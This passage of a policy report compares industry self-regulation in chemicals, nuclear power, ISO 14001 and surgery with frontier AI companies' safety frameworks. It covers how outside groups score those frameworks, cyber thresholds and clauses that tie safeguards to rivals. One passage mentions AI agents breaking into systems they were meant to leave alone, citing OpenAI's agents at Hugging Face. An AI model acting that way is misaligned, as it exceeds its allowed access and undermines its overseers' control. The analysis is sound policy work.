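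The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members' improvement sped up after 1990, while members continued at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned public attention toward the companies outside it. They also say that a shared code can protect members from blame. It can be a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, and a member accused of negligence can answer that it was following accepted practice.

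Later studies found conflicting results for different types of harm. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To account for differences between companies that joined the program and those that didn't, it used instrumental variables such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the program existed. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the program.

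In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found that the program reduced accidents. For one estimate, they assumed that pressure from pollution regulators pushed companies to join but did not otherwise affect accidents. On that assumption, membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, membership prevented only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. The larger estimate may be too high, because companies under pressure over pollution may also improve their safety. The matched estimate could be wrong too, because plants that look the same in the data can have very different managers. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

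One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion injures the company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. A company already wants to prevent explosions, so a code that spreads good methods can help. It has less reason to spend money on cutting emissions if membership alone satisfies its critics.

Membership did bring some protection. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections by the federal workplace safety agency, and possibly more lenient ones. A plant's current performance doesn't trigger these inspections, so a good reputation should help most with them. If members really had fewer accidents, inspectors may have been right to inspect them less. Membership may also have protected companies from each other's mistakes. Barnett and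 King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the new self-regulatory body formed.

The industry eventually adopted outside verification. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply to Lenox's criticism, which was that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and a new security program required third-party verification. From 2005, members also had to get outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members with other plants, 821 in all, between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*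 (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities.

Both results are disappointing for anyone who hoped that an outside check would be enough. They don't prove that certification did nothing, because ordinary variation in emissions and accidents could hide a small effect. But the certifiers checked whether a company had a proper management system, which a plant can have while still polluting heavily.

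### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' belief that another bad accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

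INPO sends experienced plant staff to inspect each member's reactors and gives every plant a confidential numerical grade. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the chief executives meet once a year in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says the institute works partly because of this peer pressure, the tough language in its reports, and the effect of its grades on insurance rates.

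A plant that resists INPO risks action by the federal regulator as well as embarrassment. Rees called this government backing a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a member to the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO can't be credited with all of this improvement, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Every operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group for measuring its effect. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor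 vessel, despite years of visits from both INPO and the regulator.

Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, attributes INPO's success mainly to insurance. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all operators help pay if one plant has a very costly accident. Devanney argues that this made them each other's insurers, and adds that a plant could hardly get insurance without joining INPO. The argument is good, but it probably gives the law too much weight. In 1979, an operator had to contribute at most $5 million per reactor, which was little compared to the reactor's value. Operators had a better reason to care about each other's mistakes, because they feared that the public and the regulator would shut down every plant.

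### A certificate for managing pollution

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, in 1996. To be certified, a site must identify how it affects the environment, set goals, train its staff and audit its own progress. An outside auditor then checks that this system exists and works as described. The standard sets no limits on pollution, and the site doesn't have to publish the audit.

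In 2005, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared certified and uncertified sites among more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution. Certified sites reduced their emissions more, even after Potoski and Prakash accounted for each site's earlier pollution and violations and for the likelihood that cleaner sites had chosen to get certified. They called the standard a "weak sword" because it has audits but no public disclosure and few penalties, and concluded that such a standard can still do some good.

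Other studies found less improvement. Philippe Barla followed 37 pulp and paper plants in Quebec month by month from 1997 to 2003. After certification, one measure of water pollution fell by about 9%, but solid waste particles and the amount of waste water did not fall. In 2011, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that certified facilities did no better on average than uncertified ones. Facilities that had put the standard into practice thoroughly did better than those that had done so superficially, although both had the same certificate. Such superficial adoption is an example of decoupling, and a customer who is shown only the certificate as proof of good management cannot tell how thoroughly the facility applied the standard.

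### The same checklist with different results

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which a surgical team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. Among other things, the team confirms the patient's identity and counts the sponges. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published results from eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

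The study had no comparison hospitals, so something else could have changed at the same time, and the staff knew researchers were watching. But the teams' behavior did change. They carried out all six basic safety steps for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 57% afterward.

Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. A 2014 study by David Urbach and colleagues covered 101 of these hospitals and more than 200,000 operations in the three months before and after each one adopted the checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

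The surgeon Lucian Leape thought the most likely explanation was that many Ontario teams had not really used the checklist. If so, a hospital could report 100% compliance because someone had ticked the boxes. But Ontario's hospitals also started with a lower death rate, which left less room to improve. The results are compatible with a reduction in deaths of up to about 20%, but not of nearly half.

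Arvid Haugen and colleagues ran a fairer test in two Norwegian hospitals, randomly choosing the order in which surgical departments started using the checklist. In their 2015 study, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. The checklist can therefore reduce harm where teams learn to use it properly. A government that only requires hospitals to report using it may do little to reduce harm.

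Results from South Carolina show how hard it is to separate the effect of a standard from the effect of other differences between the hospitals that adopt it and those that don't. Fourteen hospitals completed a voluntary program to introduce the surgical checklist. By 2013, their death rate after surgery was 22% lower than it would have been if it had followed the trend at the state's 44 other hospitals. But hospitals able to finish a demanding program may already have been improving in other ways.

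### What separated the working standards from the empty ones

| Standard | Who checked | What a poor performer faced | What happened to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | Gentle pressure from peers | Pollution no better, or worse; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | An outside certifier | Trouble with certification | No detectable further change |
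| INPO | Experienced operators | A low rank, costlier insurance, a report to the regulator | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, but no comparison group |
| ISO 14001 | An outside auditor | Loss of the certificate | Mixed results |
| Checklist in the eight hospitals | Researchers | Nothing | Large fall in deaths, but no comparison group |
| Checklist in Ontario | The hospital itself | Poor public figures on use | No clear change |

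INPO, ISO 14001 and the later version of Responsible Care all had outside inspection, so that alone cannot explain why INPO did better. INPO's inspectors knew how to run a reactor and graded how well the plant was doing it, while the other auditors mainly checked a management system. King and Lenox concluded that a standard needs "informed outsiders" who can also impose penalties. King later added that effective programs have a forum for changing their rules (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

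Penalties matter most when following the standard is against a company's interests. The eight hospitals faced no penalties, but their surgeons still had strong reasons to want their patients to live. Chemical companies could also gain from preventing explosions. But cutting routine emissions cost them money and mostly helped their neighbors, and a standard without penalties failed in that case.

Many of the same oil companies drill offshore in both American and European waters. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), reported that from 2004 to 2009 the rate of deaths per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters. Since the companies were largely the same, more careful companies choosing to drill in Europe probably explains little of the difference. Local conditions and how deaths are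 reported may explain some of it, but the commission put most of the blame on culture and regulation.

In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the safety standards while also lobbying for the industry. An industry representative told the commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any company could meet. The government then adopted many of them as regulations. Britain and Norway instead required each company to show that it had a complete system for managing its risks. After the spill, the commission recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* notes that the institute was meant to supplement government oversight.

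When an accident at one company can hurt the others, companies have a reason to police each other, but they can also respond by protecting the industry's image. King and Lenox make this point about Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Fishermen who overfish will run out of fish whatever the public thinks, but chemical companies shared a reputation, which their trade association could defend by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

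A company can also improve on a real measure of safety that is a poor guide to its worst risk. BP reported in 2009 that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% in ten years. Yet an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005, and its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010. Investigators found that BP had measured and rewarded preventing ordinary workplace injuries, such as slips and sprains, and paid too little attention to the failures that cause explosions.

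### How far these lessons carry to AI

AI has one advantage over the chemical industry, which is that fewer companies are involved. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical companies, while METR counted only twelve AI companies with frontier safety frameworks. In a small group, members can easily see who is lagging, and one or two large members may care enough about the industry's future to do more than their share. Rees thought that a small membership had also helped INPO, the US nuclear power industry's safety organization.

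Regulation limited competition in electricity, so nuclear operators hardly competed with each other and could share their mistakes without losing customers. An AI company that shares its mistakes with competitors may reveal how it trains its models or give them something to use in their advertising. Antitrust law can also make it risky for competitors to agree on penalties for breaking shared standards, a problem King and Lenox raise about the chemical industry.

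AI companies are also less certain to suffer from one another's accidents. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for every AI company, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. But after a smaller accident, customers might move to a competitor. The other companies would then gain from the accident and have little reason to help prevent the next one.

AI practice changes much faster than the practices in any of these studies. A nuclear plant runs for decades, so an inspector can return to the same equipment year after year. The studies of Responsible Care drew on ten or more years of data on similar plants. An AI company may release several models in the time it takes to design such a study, each with new abilities and different safeguards. The published results would describe safeguards the company no longer used. A standard that lists particular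 tests will also go out of date sooner than one that specifies what the tests must be able to find.

Selection also makes AI hard to study. Most leading developers already have frameworks, which leaves few similar companies for comparison. Companies without a framework tend to have less capable models, so a lower risk among them would not show whether the frameworks work.

The hardest problem is that the worst harms from AI have not happened. At 4 accidents a year per 100 plants, 3,000 chemical plants have 120 accidents a year, enough to show quickly whether the accident rate has changed a lot. If each of twelve AI companies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the industry would have one about every 83 years on average. A standard that halved the risk would lengthen that to about 167 years, and nobody could detect the improvement by waiting to count catastrophes.

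Other industries where disasters are rare count the smaller failures that come before them. Nuclear operators count unplanned shutdowns, and the offshore regulator recorded 79 losses of well control in the Gulf of Mexico between 1996 and 2009. AI companies could count successful jailbreaks, stolen model weights, and cases in which an AI agent breaks into a system it was supposed to leave alone, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But engineers know fairly well how a stuck valve can lead to a meltdown, and nobody knows nearly as much about how these AI incidents would lead to a catastrophe. Twelve companies could all report fewer jailbreaks every year, as BP reported fewer injuries, while the risk of a catastrophe stayed the same or grew.

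## Comparing what the published frameworks commit companies to

Because there have been no disasters to count, outsiders mostly judge AI companies' precautions by what the companies have published. The twelve frontier safety frameworks have similar headings, but the text under them varies much more, and a good deal of it leaves the company free to decide later.

### How one policy became twelve

The earliest frameworks came from a small professional circle around METR and Anthropic. In August 2024, almost a year after Anthropic's first policy, METR's first comparison covered only three frameworks. METR still offers to help any leading developer considering writing one.

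Governments added pressure in May 2024 with the Seoul promise, in which sixteen companies committed to publishing safety frameworks. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the promise nor published a framework.

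Under the Seoul commitments, companies promised to set risk thresholds that define when a model is too dangerous. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have published frameworks, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no capability thresholds for any of them.

The companies also learn from each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have all published frameworks and which issues technical reports on putting them into practice. One of these reports, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), draws on discussions in which experts from the member companies compared their approaches to cyberattacks, and it describes an "emerging industry consensus". Such discussions can quickly spread both good methods and blind spots among competitors.

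The laws came after the companies' frameworks and adopted their form, much as American judges had accepted employers' own grievance procedures as a sign of fair treatment. Now that California requires the largest developers to publish a framework, the number of frameworks is weaker evidence of what companies would do voluntarily. The laws also require some things that the companies had often left out. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that signers of the European Code must define at least one level of danger that their models have not yet reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest level.

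In China, safety frameworks have spread mainly through company pledges and a template. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for other developers to adopt, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. DeepSeek has no framework of its own, but Zhang and colleagues cite a report that it has tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results.

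The latest international promise is looser than the Seoul one. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. That wording means a signer could skip outside testing and still claim to have kept its promise. The Seoul signers had accepted a deadline and agreed to set their own risk limits. The Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limits, and Google and Meta did not sign it.

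### What nearly all of them contain

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for holding back a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
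| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The frameworks include 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%. Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere has only four.

All twelve companies include oversight and a plan for updates, which are fairly easy to promise. The two rarest elements could be much harder on a company, because one requires stopping work on a valuable model and the other requires testing thoroughly enough to find unwelcome results. Companies that copied the easier commitments would produce this pattern. But apart from xAI, the companies that lack these two elements do not build the most capable models, so they may have had less reason to include them.

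The frameworks also cover different risks. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google's adds harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that pursue the wrong goals. Cohere's covers malware and illegal discrimination but leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons because, the company says, research on those risks from AI is too immature. A company that only wanted to match its peers would probably have included those weapons.

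A count like METR's also gives firm and loose rules equal weight. The passage METR quotes to show that xAI has capability thresholds describes thresholds that the company "may utilize".

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five of the frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, with international standards for managing risk, which organizations use in fields such as medical devices. Under these standards, an organization defines what it means by risk, explains how it decides which risks matter, and connects its test results to how likely and how severe the harm would be. The AI companies often state none of this, so a reader may learn that a certain test result calls for stronger safeguards but not how much danger it represents.

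The standards also call for a company to give the people managing its risks enough staff and money, but most of the frameworks are vague about this or don't mention it. Some frameworks go further than the standards in other ways. They provide for outside stress tests, which the standards rarely mention, and for reports of serious incidents, which the main general standards do not explicitly address. The standards are also abstract, and they change slowly because the body behind most of them reviews each one only every five years.

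### Putting a score on the text

Stelling and colleagues carried out their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from a proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score runs from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them.

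Anthropic scored highest in SaferAI's ratings with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 20% and 18%, although their frameworks have all nine of METR's elements. METR checks whether a framework covers a subject, while SaferAI rates how fully and firmly it does, so a company can include all nine elements and still score low.

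Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against a deliberately demanding standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it controls a third of its risk. The detailed results are more useful than the totals. OpenAI, for example, gives figures for how large a severe harm is, but not for how likely it would have to be to become unacceptable. No company gives figures for both, and none sets a measurable target for its safeguards on released models, such as a maximum share of jailbreaks that may succeed.

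The gap between the best provisions and the typical ones is widest in governance. OpenAI scored 90% for both the internal group that advises its leaders on safety and a board committee that can demand information from those leaders. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer responsible for its framework. Most companies scored zero on that measure, and seven of the twelve, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audits.

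The study scores only the published frameworks, so a careless company that writes a good one can outscore a careful company that writes little. The criteria also check whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company could earn a high score for a precise threshold that it had set far too high. The ranking also depends on the evidence used. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also looks at conduct and research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

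Scoring also takes judgment. Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others reviewed them all. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Three people who worked on the comparison with international standards also belong to SaferAI, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it seems. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

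### What the best of every company would add up to

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among its peers for each criterion. The table shows the method with three invented companies and three criteria of equal weight.

| | Outside audit | Named risk officer | Thresholds with numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
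| Company B | 0% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Company C | 10% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The last row averages the highest score in each column. Company A scores highest of the three, but it could double its score just by adopting practices that B and C already have. If all three had adopted each other's best practices, their rows would be identical and each would score 50%.

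For the twelve real companies, the ceiling is 54%, which is three times the median and 20 percentage points above Anthropic's score. By this measure, many companies could say that their frameworks match typical practice in the industry, but none could say that its framework matches the best practice. The difference could matter in a case like *The T.J. Hooper*, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use SaferAI's detailed scores to find the one company that had promised a particular precaution.

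The 54% is probably somewhat too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores favors scores that were set too high by mistake. Suppose all twelve companies deserve 25% on some criterion, but the scorers wrongly give a company 50% one time in ten. The chance that at least one company gets the higher score is 1 − 0.9¹² = 72%, so the ceiling for that criterion would average 43% instead of 25%. Mistakes of this kind are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because each score comes with quotations and reasons, and some of the largest differences are about simple facts, such as whether the framework names a risk committee.

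The ceiling also depends on how credible the strongest promises are. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capability. G42, for instance, scored 90% for both its risk committee and its yearly outside audit. Such a company may have worked harder on its framework than the leaders did, or it may find ambitious promises easy to make because fewer people will press it to keep them.

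### Commitments that changed

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both lost points. Google's earlier version gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of a model substantially accelerating AI research. The September 2025 version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no figure. Google also merged two cyber thresholds into one and removed the names of the three internal councils that oversaw the framework.

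In a February 2025 draft of its framework, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside tests and wrote only that it "may" notify the authorities. It also removed specific capability thresholds that its model Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded in tests of hacking ability.

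Neither company gave a clear justification. A company might remove a number for a good reason, such as the number being arbitrary or the test behind it no longer being informative, or because a model was about to cross it. Without an explanation, an outsider can't tell which. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a more important commitment, its promise to pause unilaterally, but it published a long account of its reasons. The explanation doesn't restore the commitment, but critics can at least dispute the reasoning.

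Some changes have made the frameworks stricter. In April 2026 Google introduced lower thresholds, which call for a proportionate response before a model reaches the most dangerous level. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, Google also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Anthropic has had five versions of its policy since February 2026, including the one that dropped the pause.

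Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. Most of the text dates from 2023, although OpenAI last revised it in April 2025. The company still used the 2025 thresholds when it assessed Astra in September 2026. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes layers of protection from research to release.

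### One model and three lines for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are worth comparing closely because the Frontier Model Forum found broad agreement on them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out what three of the companies wrote about them.

OpenAI has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes the obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

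The September 2025 version of Google's framework has a single threshold for cyberattacks, based on consequences. A model crosses it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The lower thresholds Google added in April 2026 do not cover cyberattacks.

Anthropic listed dangerous hacking abilities in version 2.2 of its policy but wrote that the exact threshold and corresponding safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still tests for these abilities but does not commit to strengthening its safeguards in response to any result.

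Suppose Larch can break into a reasonably well-protected company network and steal its data with no human help, but can't find new flaws in the best-protected systems.

| Policy | What the company asks | Does Larch cross the line? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Can it automate whole attacks on reasonably protected targets? | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | Can it defeat many well-protected systems by itself? | No |
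| Google, September 2025 | Would it add severe expected harm? | It depends on the estimate |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No cyber threshold | There is no line |

To answer Google's question, the company has to estimate what criminals would do with Larch if nothing stopped them. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage when it does. Suppose that without AI there would be 1,000 serious attacks a year, of which 5% would succeed and cause $10 million in damage each, for a total of $500 million. One analyst expects criminals to adopt Larch slowly and make 1,200 attacks with a 6% success rate, which would raise the total by $220 million to $720 million. Another expects 4,000 attacks with the same success rate, which would raise it by $1.9 billion to $2.4 billion.

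If "severe" means an extra $1 billion a year, Larch crosses Google's line in the second forecast but not in the first, although the test results are the same in both. Google's wording contains no such figure, so its staff would have to decide both which forecast to use and what "severe" means. There is a case for Google's approach, since the public cares about harm. OpenAI's approach is easier to apply, but a model can reach High without having much effect on actual crime.

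Other companies set different thresholds. Meta's concerns a company network with the best available protection, such as full patching, so Larch could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Meta's. Amazon asks whether a model gives a moderately skilled person more help than public tools already do in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks.

The consensus that the Frontier Model Forum describes is therefore real but limited. The companies mostly worry about the same two things: models that help unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks alone. The Forum concedes that nobody has defined how much help counts as "significant", and that companies don't agree on what good security looks like. Its report's list of company thresholds even includes wording that Anthropic dropped the same month.

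These differences became more important when OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September 2026. The versions of Google's and Anthropic's frameworks that Anterola and colleagues compared had no equivalent level. A model like Astra could have crossed only the single threshold in Google's framework and would have crossed none in Anthropic's. Either company might still have protected such a model just as carefully, but its framework would not have required it to.

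OpenAI's decision also shows that a company can read vague wording strictly. The expert-led tests OpenAI described involved a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A company that wanted a looser reading could have argued that these did not amount to "many" critical systems.

### Copying or still learning

If companies wrote their frameworks to protect themselves from blame, the frameworks would have similar headings over vague text. A judge or journalist checking whether a company has a proper framework will look for the usual parts, and every extra detail gives the company another way to fall short. But frameworks in a young field would look much the same, because people usually agree on which dangers to worry about well before they agree on how to measure them. The cyber thresholds are also evidence against simple copying, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worded theirs differently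 when they could easily have used the same sentence.

SaferAI's separate scores for each group of criteria help to distinguish the two explanations, because the youth of the field explains the low scores in risk analysis much better than those in governance. In risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, the median is 17% and the peer ceiling is only 39%. No company does this well, as one would expect if the methods don't exist yet. In governance, the median is 20% but the peer ceiling is 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal audits, and an AI company doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to write down who can stop a release.

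The governance gap could also have an innocent explanation. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, but it had recently named three oversight councils, so it presumably had some governance in place. Large companies may have procedures that they didn't think to include in a framework about AI. In that case, the low score reflects what Google put in writing, which matters to anyone who wants to hold the company to it, but is weak evidence of how the company makes decisions.

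Some of the omissions are harder to explain by inexperience. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has yet listed, and none scored above 10%. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated team effort to do this, and researchers have published methods for it. Companies that were simply learning would be unlikely to drop a good idea from their documents, although OpenAI may have continued the work without promising to.

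Twelve companies could also leave the same gap in their frameworks knowingly and independently, if each had the same incentive to. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that the frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies and governments would work together after one. Mengesha blames incentives, because a company that pays for such preparations bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit.

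OpenAI's rewrite should provide some better evidence, because the company now has experience with a model at its highest cyber threshold. If it has learned from Astra, it should be able to say more precisely how many systems a model must defeat to count as Critical, and which test results would determine whether a model qualifies. If the new version keeps the same headings but has fewer specifics, it would be much harder to attribute the changes to learning.

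## Reading the clauses that tie one company's safeguards to its rivals'

Several frameworks contain competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises that depend on what rival companies do. Some let a company weaken its safeguards to match its rivals', and others require it to strengthen them to match. The usual basis for allowing weaker safeguards is marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the risk from rivals' models.

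### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that if another developer releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that type of danger. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information supporting the claim that they are.

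The reasoning holds if anyone can download a rival's model that writes the same attack code as Larch, the hypothetical model, because a filter on Larch would then mostly annoy honest users. It is weaker if the rival's model is expensive or unreliable, or if the rival may soon fix its safeguards.

Much depends on what OpenAI considers a meaningful increase. Suppose a rival's unguarded model helps criminals carry out 100 serious attacks a year, and removing Larch's filter would lead to 5 more by people who would never have found the rival's model. Larch's maker could reasonably call that a small increase. If ten companies reasoned the same way and each added 5 attacks, the total would rise to 150, even though no company considered its own increase meaningful.

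The requirement that a company keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's stops the two from taking turns undercutting each other, because the one with weaker safeguards can never use the other's as grounds to relax its own. But the least careful developer still determines how far the others can relax theirs. The requirement also gives companies some protection from blame, since one that has relaxed its safeguards can truthfully tell a jury that it was more careful than its rival, even if both were careless.

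When OpenAI finishes rewriting its framework, the condition to look for is a requirement to publicly announce any use of the clause. Without it, outsiders might never learn that OpenAI had used the clause.

Google's wording is looser. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google warned that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. In the 2026 version, it still writes that some measures protect society only if all relevant organizations match them. This statement describes when the measures work and does not by itself permit Google to do anything. Google does allow itself weaker security when similar models are already public, but that option is easier to defend than a general right to match rivals.

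Meta's 2025 framework includes the comparison in the threshold itself. A model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta lists, and Meta promises to stop development if it cannot reduce the risk. Any test of added danger needs a comparison like this, because a model that only repeats a chemistry textbook adds no danger.

A problem arises if rivals' models count among the things that already exist. Suppose Larch and a rival's model could each guide a small group through making a nerve agent. Only the first model finished would uniquely enable the attack when it was completed. Once both were available, neither would be unique, even though withdrawing both would prevent the attack.

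The public could also be less likely to learn that Meta had used its test than that OpenAI had used its clause. OpenAI has to announce that it is relaxing a safeguard, but Meta could conclude that its model never reached the critical level and so have nothing to relax or announce.

A company can avoid this problem by comparing its model with what was possible at a fixed date. In its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. Its example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's later release does not change the answer.

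### How Anthropic's exception became its starting point

Anthropic's policy began with a narrow exception based on competitors' behavior. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how that exception grew. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe if not stopped, and AI could help with the defense.

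In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In return, it promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger. The rival no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a disaster, so ordinary competition could be enough to trigger the exception.

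This exception was in a footnote. On the first page of the May 2025 version, Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A reader would naturally take that to mean Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic now has a table with one column for what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help create new biological weapons, for example, it promises protections at least as strong as those it already has. Its recommendation for the industry is harder to meet and would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by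 state-level adversaries. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

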